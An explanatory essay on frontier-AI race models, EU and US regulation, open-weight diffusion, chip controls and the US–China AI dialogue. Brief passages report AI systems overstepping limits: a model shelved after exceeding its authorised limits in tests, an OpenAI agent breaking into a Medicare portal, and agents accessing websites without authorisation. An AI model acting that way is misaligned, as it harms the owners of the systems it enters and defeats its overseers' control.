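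A one-sided rule can make the stronger team lose the race, but its effect on safety depends on how strict it is. A minimum of 0.3 makes disaster more likely than having no rule, while a minimum of 0.6 makes it less likely because it slows the stronger team so much that the weaker one can win while taking fewer safety shortcuts. The lower risk wouldn't reassure a government that considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, but a third country might well prefer it.

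Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have capabilities that could be anything from 0 to 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 67%, because a team that sees a close rival takes more risks. A law that makes developers publish their test results could therefore speed up a race. The effect is probably small in practice, since companies already advertise their benchmark scores, but it is a reason to send some results to a regulator in confidence.

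### What the race model leaves out

In the model, the race ends when one developer wins, and the losers get nothing of their own. In practice, developers have overtaken each other for years, and companies in second or third place still earn billions. A developer that expects another chance in six months has less reason to risk everything on its current release.

The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to the developer. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that a system may need some safety to work in the real world at all. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay within its authorised limits in tests, and few customers would want an agent like that. But this incentive covers only the failures that customers notice, and a system that helps a stranger make a biological weapon can still do its ordinary work very well.

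The most important question for policy is how much a rule slows developers. Publishing a safety framework hardly slows a developer, but going a year without training slows it enormously. The 0.6 minimum is much more like a year-long training pause than like anything in California's SB 53.

The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator, and researchers have since modelled regulation directly. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race with many rounds. Teams that skip precautions move faster but risk a setback, and they may be caught and punished. When the race is short, teams that ignore safety tend to win, often harming everyone else. Regulation helps only where a team's fastest strategy is bad for society. In some long races, forcing every team to be cautious does more harm than good because the benefits of faster innovation outweigh the risks.

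*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, a 2022 paper by members of the same group, simulates races in which teams choose whether to promise to be safe. Punishing only the teams that broke a promise led to good outcomes in the short races studied. The White House accord includes promises but no punishment for breaking them. Because these simulations use simplified players, they can show which conditions matter but not which of those conditions hold between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

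### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the European Union often sets rules for the rest of the world without negotiating with anyone. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for this, and frontier AI meets some better than others.

| Bradford's condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A large market | The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy consumers |
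| The capacity to enforce rules | Large fines, but few staff who have tested frontier models |
| The will to set strict rules | Stricter than American law on coverage, disclosure and withdrawal |
| Targets that can't move away | The duties depend on where a company offers a model, and European customers stay where they are |
| A product or process that is costly to divide by region | True of training and most risk testing, but not of release |

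The last condition is the weakest. A developer trains a model once, so a European rule about training or risk assessment also affects the model that Americans and Indians use. But the developer can easily turn off a finished model, or one of its features, for European users. European rules about how a company builds and tests a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what it may offer.

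*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which EU rules lead companies to change what they offer elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act to have both effects, and the EU to have more influence than the US or China. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, when the draft Act mainly covered uses such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers added the duties for frontier models later.

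There is some evidence of a de facto effect on frontier safety. Leading developers generally use one safety framework for a model they sell worldwide. In September 2025, about two months after the Commission published its Code of Practice, Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its framework. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, though Google may have planned the change anyway. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework that April, then signed the Code in the summer. The Code's drafters also built on what companies were already doing, so the influence ran both ways.

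Other governments have copied selectively. Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on high-impact uses, but its compute threshold for safety duties is 10^26 operations, the American figure. Colorado's 2024 Act also borrowed from the EU's approach, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

The prediction that Brussels would have more influence than Washington now looks doubtful for frontier models. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which counted 59 notable American models in the previous year and one British one. When most developers are in one country, its government can affect other countries' access to models with a letter. The export controls on Fable 5 cut off European customers within hours, and a White House request delayed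 British testers' access to new models. An American decision not to regulate affects other countries just as easily, because they then have to test or restrict a product that its home government has not regulated.

### Delayed releases and relocation

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times:

- **Meta** said in 2024 that it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, likewise gave EU companies no rights to the model, though Europeans could use products that others built with it.
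- **OpenAI** launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of the following February. In July 2025 it also launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites, later in Europe than in America.
- **Apple** brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the EU's competition law for digital markets.

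These cases support the claim that strict rules delay releases. But they all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the companies complained mostly about privacy and competition law. Most delays lasted months rather than years. In 2026, the clearest cases of Europeans going without a frontier model, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, had an American cause.

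Withholding a model from the EU can also shift legal duties to a smaller company. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. A start-up in Lyon could then be responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is only limited evidence that strict rules drive companies away. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, warned that the Code would throttle the development and release of frontier models in Europe, but Meta kept its European users and remained bound by the AI Act. By not signing, it gave up only a convenient way of showing that it complies with the Act.

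No leading developer appears to have moved its research because of an AI safety law. Moving would achieve little, because the New York and EU laws apply regardless of where a developer has its offices. Europe also had few frontier developers to lose. Founders might still choose not to start companies there, but nobody can count how many have made that choice.

Rules about hardware and investment have had a clearer effect on where companies work. Manus, a start-up with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and press reports linked the move to American restrictions on chips and on investment in Chinese AI. Chinese developers have also got around chip controls by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, because the controls depend on where the hardware is or who owns it. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department issued an interim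 rule on 16 November to close this loophole.

### Open-weight models cross borders

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, users in other countries get a model shaped by the developer's choices and its home country's rules. CAISI's 2025 study found that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards and that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. A company in Brazil that builds on one of DeepSeek's models may get both problems.

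National regulators can do little about copies of a model once its parameters are public. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's parameters.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Both estimates depend on public benchmarks, which can overstate the ability of models trained to do well on them, and neither covers models released later in 2026.

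Suppose an American developer finishes a model in March that is very good at hacking, and lets only vetted customers use its full abilities. With a lag of three to seven months, anyone could start running a comparable open-weight model between June and October. The American safeguards would give banks and hospitals those months to fix their networks, but would only delay criminals from getting the same ability. A stricter American law would also only delay them, unless it came with some limit on what developers elsewhere publish.

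### Would regulation give China the lead?

A leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, so a federal law would bind them both. Opponents of American regulation fear a different case, in which only the stronger team has to meet a minimum standard.

Suppose a third team joins the race. Two American teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.65, a Chinese team has 0.5, and e is still 1. With no rule, the leader has to hold safety to 0.05 to beat its American rival. If the United States sets a minimum safety level of 0.15, the rival's best score falls to 0.5, the same as the Chinese team's, and the leader can win with safety near 0.2. The chance of disaster falls from about 95% to 80%, and the United States still wins. A national rule can thus let the leading team use its lead over foreign developers for safety, which domestic competition would otherwise prevent.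 If the minimum went above 0.2, the Chinese team would win.

The argument about China is therefore much stronger against some rules than others. If the lead is seven months, a rule that delayed every new model by 30 days would use up about a seventh of it, or a third if the lead is only three months. A disclosure duty would use up almost none. A year without training would use up more than the whole lead, so a long halt makes sense only if China stops too or if the danger it averts is worse than losing the lead.

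Access to chips probably affects the lead more than safety paperwork does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In the race model, selling a rival the means to catch up narrows Δ and leaves the leader less room for safety. An administration that opposes safety rules to protect the lead would have a more convincing case if it were equally strict about chip sales.

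Chinese developers are also regulated. The CAC's filing process hasn't stopped them from producing models that worry American officials, so binding rules are evidently compatible with fast development. But rules about content do little to improve the kind of safety that matters in the race.

That may be changing. Delo reports that the CAC has called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, and that the government has sent officials from the CAC and China's main planning agency to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such limits would help the United States more than most American laws could, because they would slow the spread of strong open-weight models. But several ministries share the work, and many of the best Chinese experts are at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. No published evidence shows whether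 the discussions led to any limits.

### The US–China dialogue

Chinese and American officials held their first AI talks in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. After President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

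The United States calls its dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China as saying it "respects the US side's wording".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to stop non-state groups from gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

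Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", whereas China wants the United Nations to have a central role.

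The two sides confirmed 27 November for the next session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published results by early December. The presidents expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and the incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. It is sensible to judge them by that standard, because a hotline can be worth having even if neither side slows its AI development.

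But a hotline is useful only if governments learn of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither government yet clearly requires a company to report when its AI agent attacks someone else.

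The threshold would strongly affect which incidents the two governments had to report to each other. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the portal that an OpenAI agent broke into had been a Chinese one instead of Medicare's, the United States would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. The lower threshold would reveal more near misses but also require each government to admit more often that its companies' agents had broken into the other country's systems.

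### Sharing tests and recognising the results

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. It already exists for chemicals. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, so a regulator in Canada can rely on a study from Germany without observing it.

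Frontier AI has no comparable agreement, and the United States and China have not announced work on one. Bessent proposed exchanging best practices, which is a much earlier step. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Without some agreement on those requirements, neither country would know what the other's certificate meant.

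The most developed cooperation is among American allies. In November 2024, bodies from nine countries and the EU formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud, while Britain led tests of hacking. The British testers examined how their own choices, such as how many attempts to allow, changed the scores.

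Choices about how to test a model are the main technical obstacle to institutes recognizing each other's results. Scores on hacking tests depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use, so two honest institutes could test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. They would have to agree on the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and which safeguards to switch off before either could rely on the other's result.

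Secrecy is harder to deal with. The NSA is very unlikely to tell China a hacking threshold that it keeps from American companies, and a good test contains attack methods that a rival's spies would want. An American official also wouldn't learn much from a Chinese filing certificate about what the model could do to a power grid.

Open-weight models would be the easiest place for two countries to start comparing test results, because officials in both can run the same published model on their own computers and neither side has to hand over a secret one. They could agree on a few tests that contain no sensitive attack methods, run them separately and compare the scores. Matching scores would give each side some reason to trust the other's testers. If the scores differed, the two groups could look for the cause using a model that both already had.
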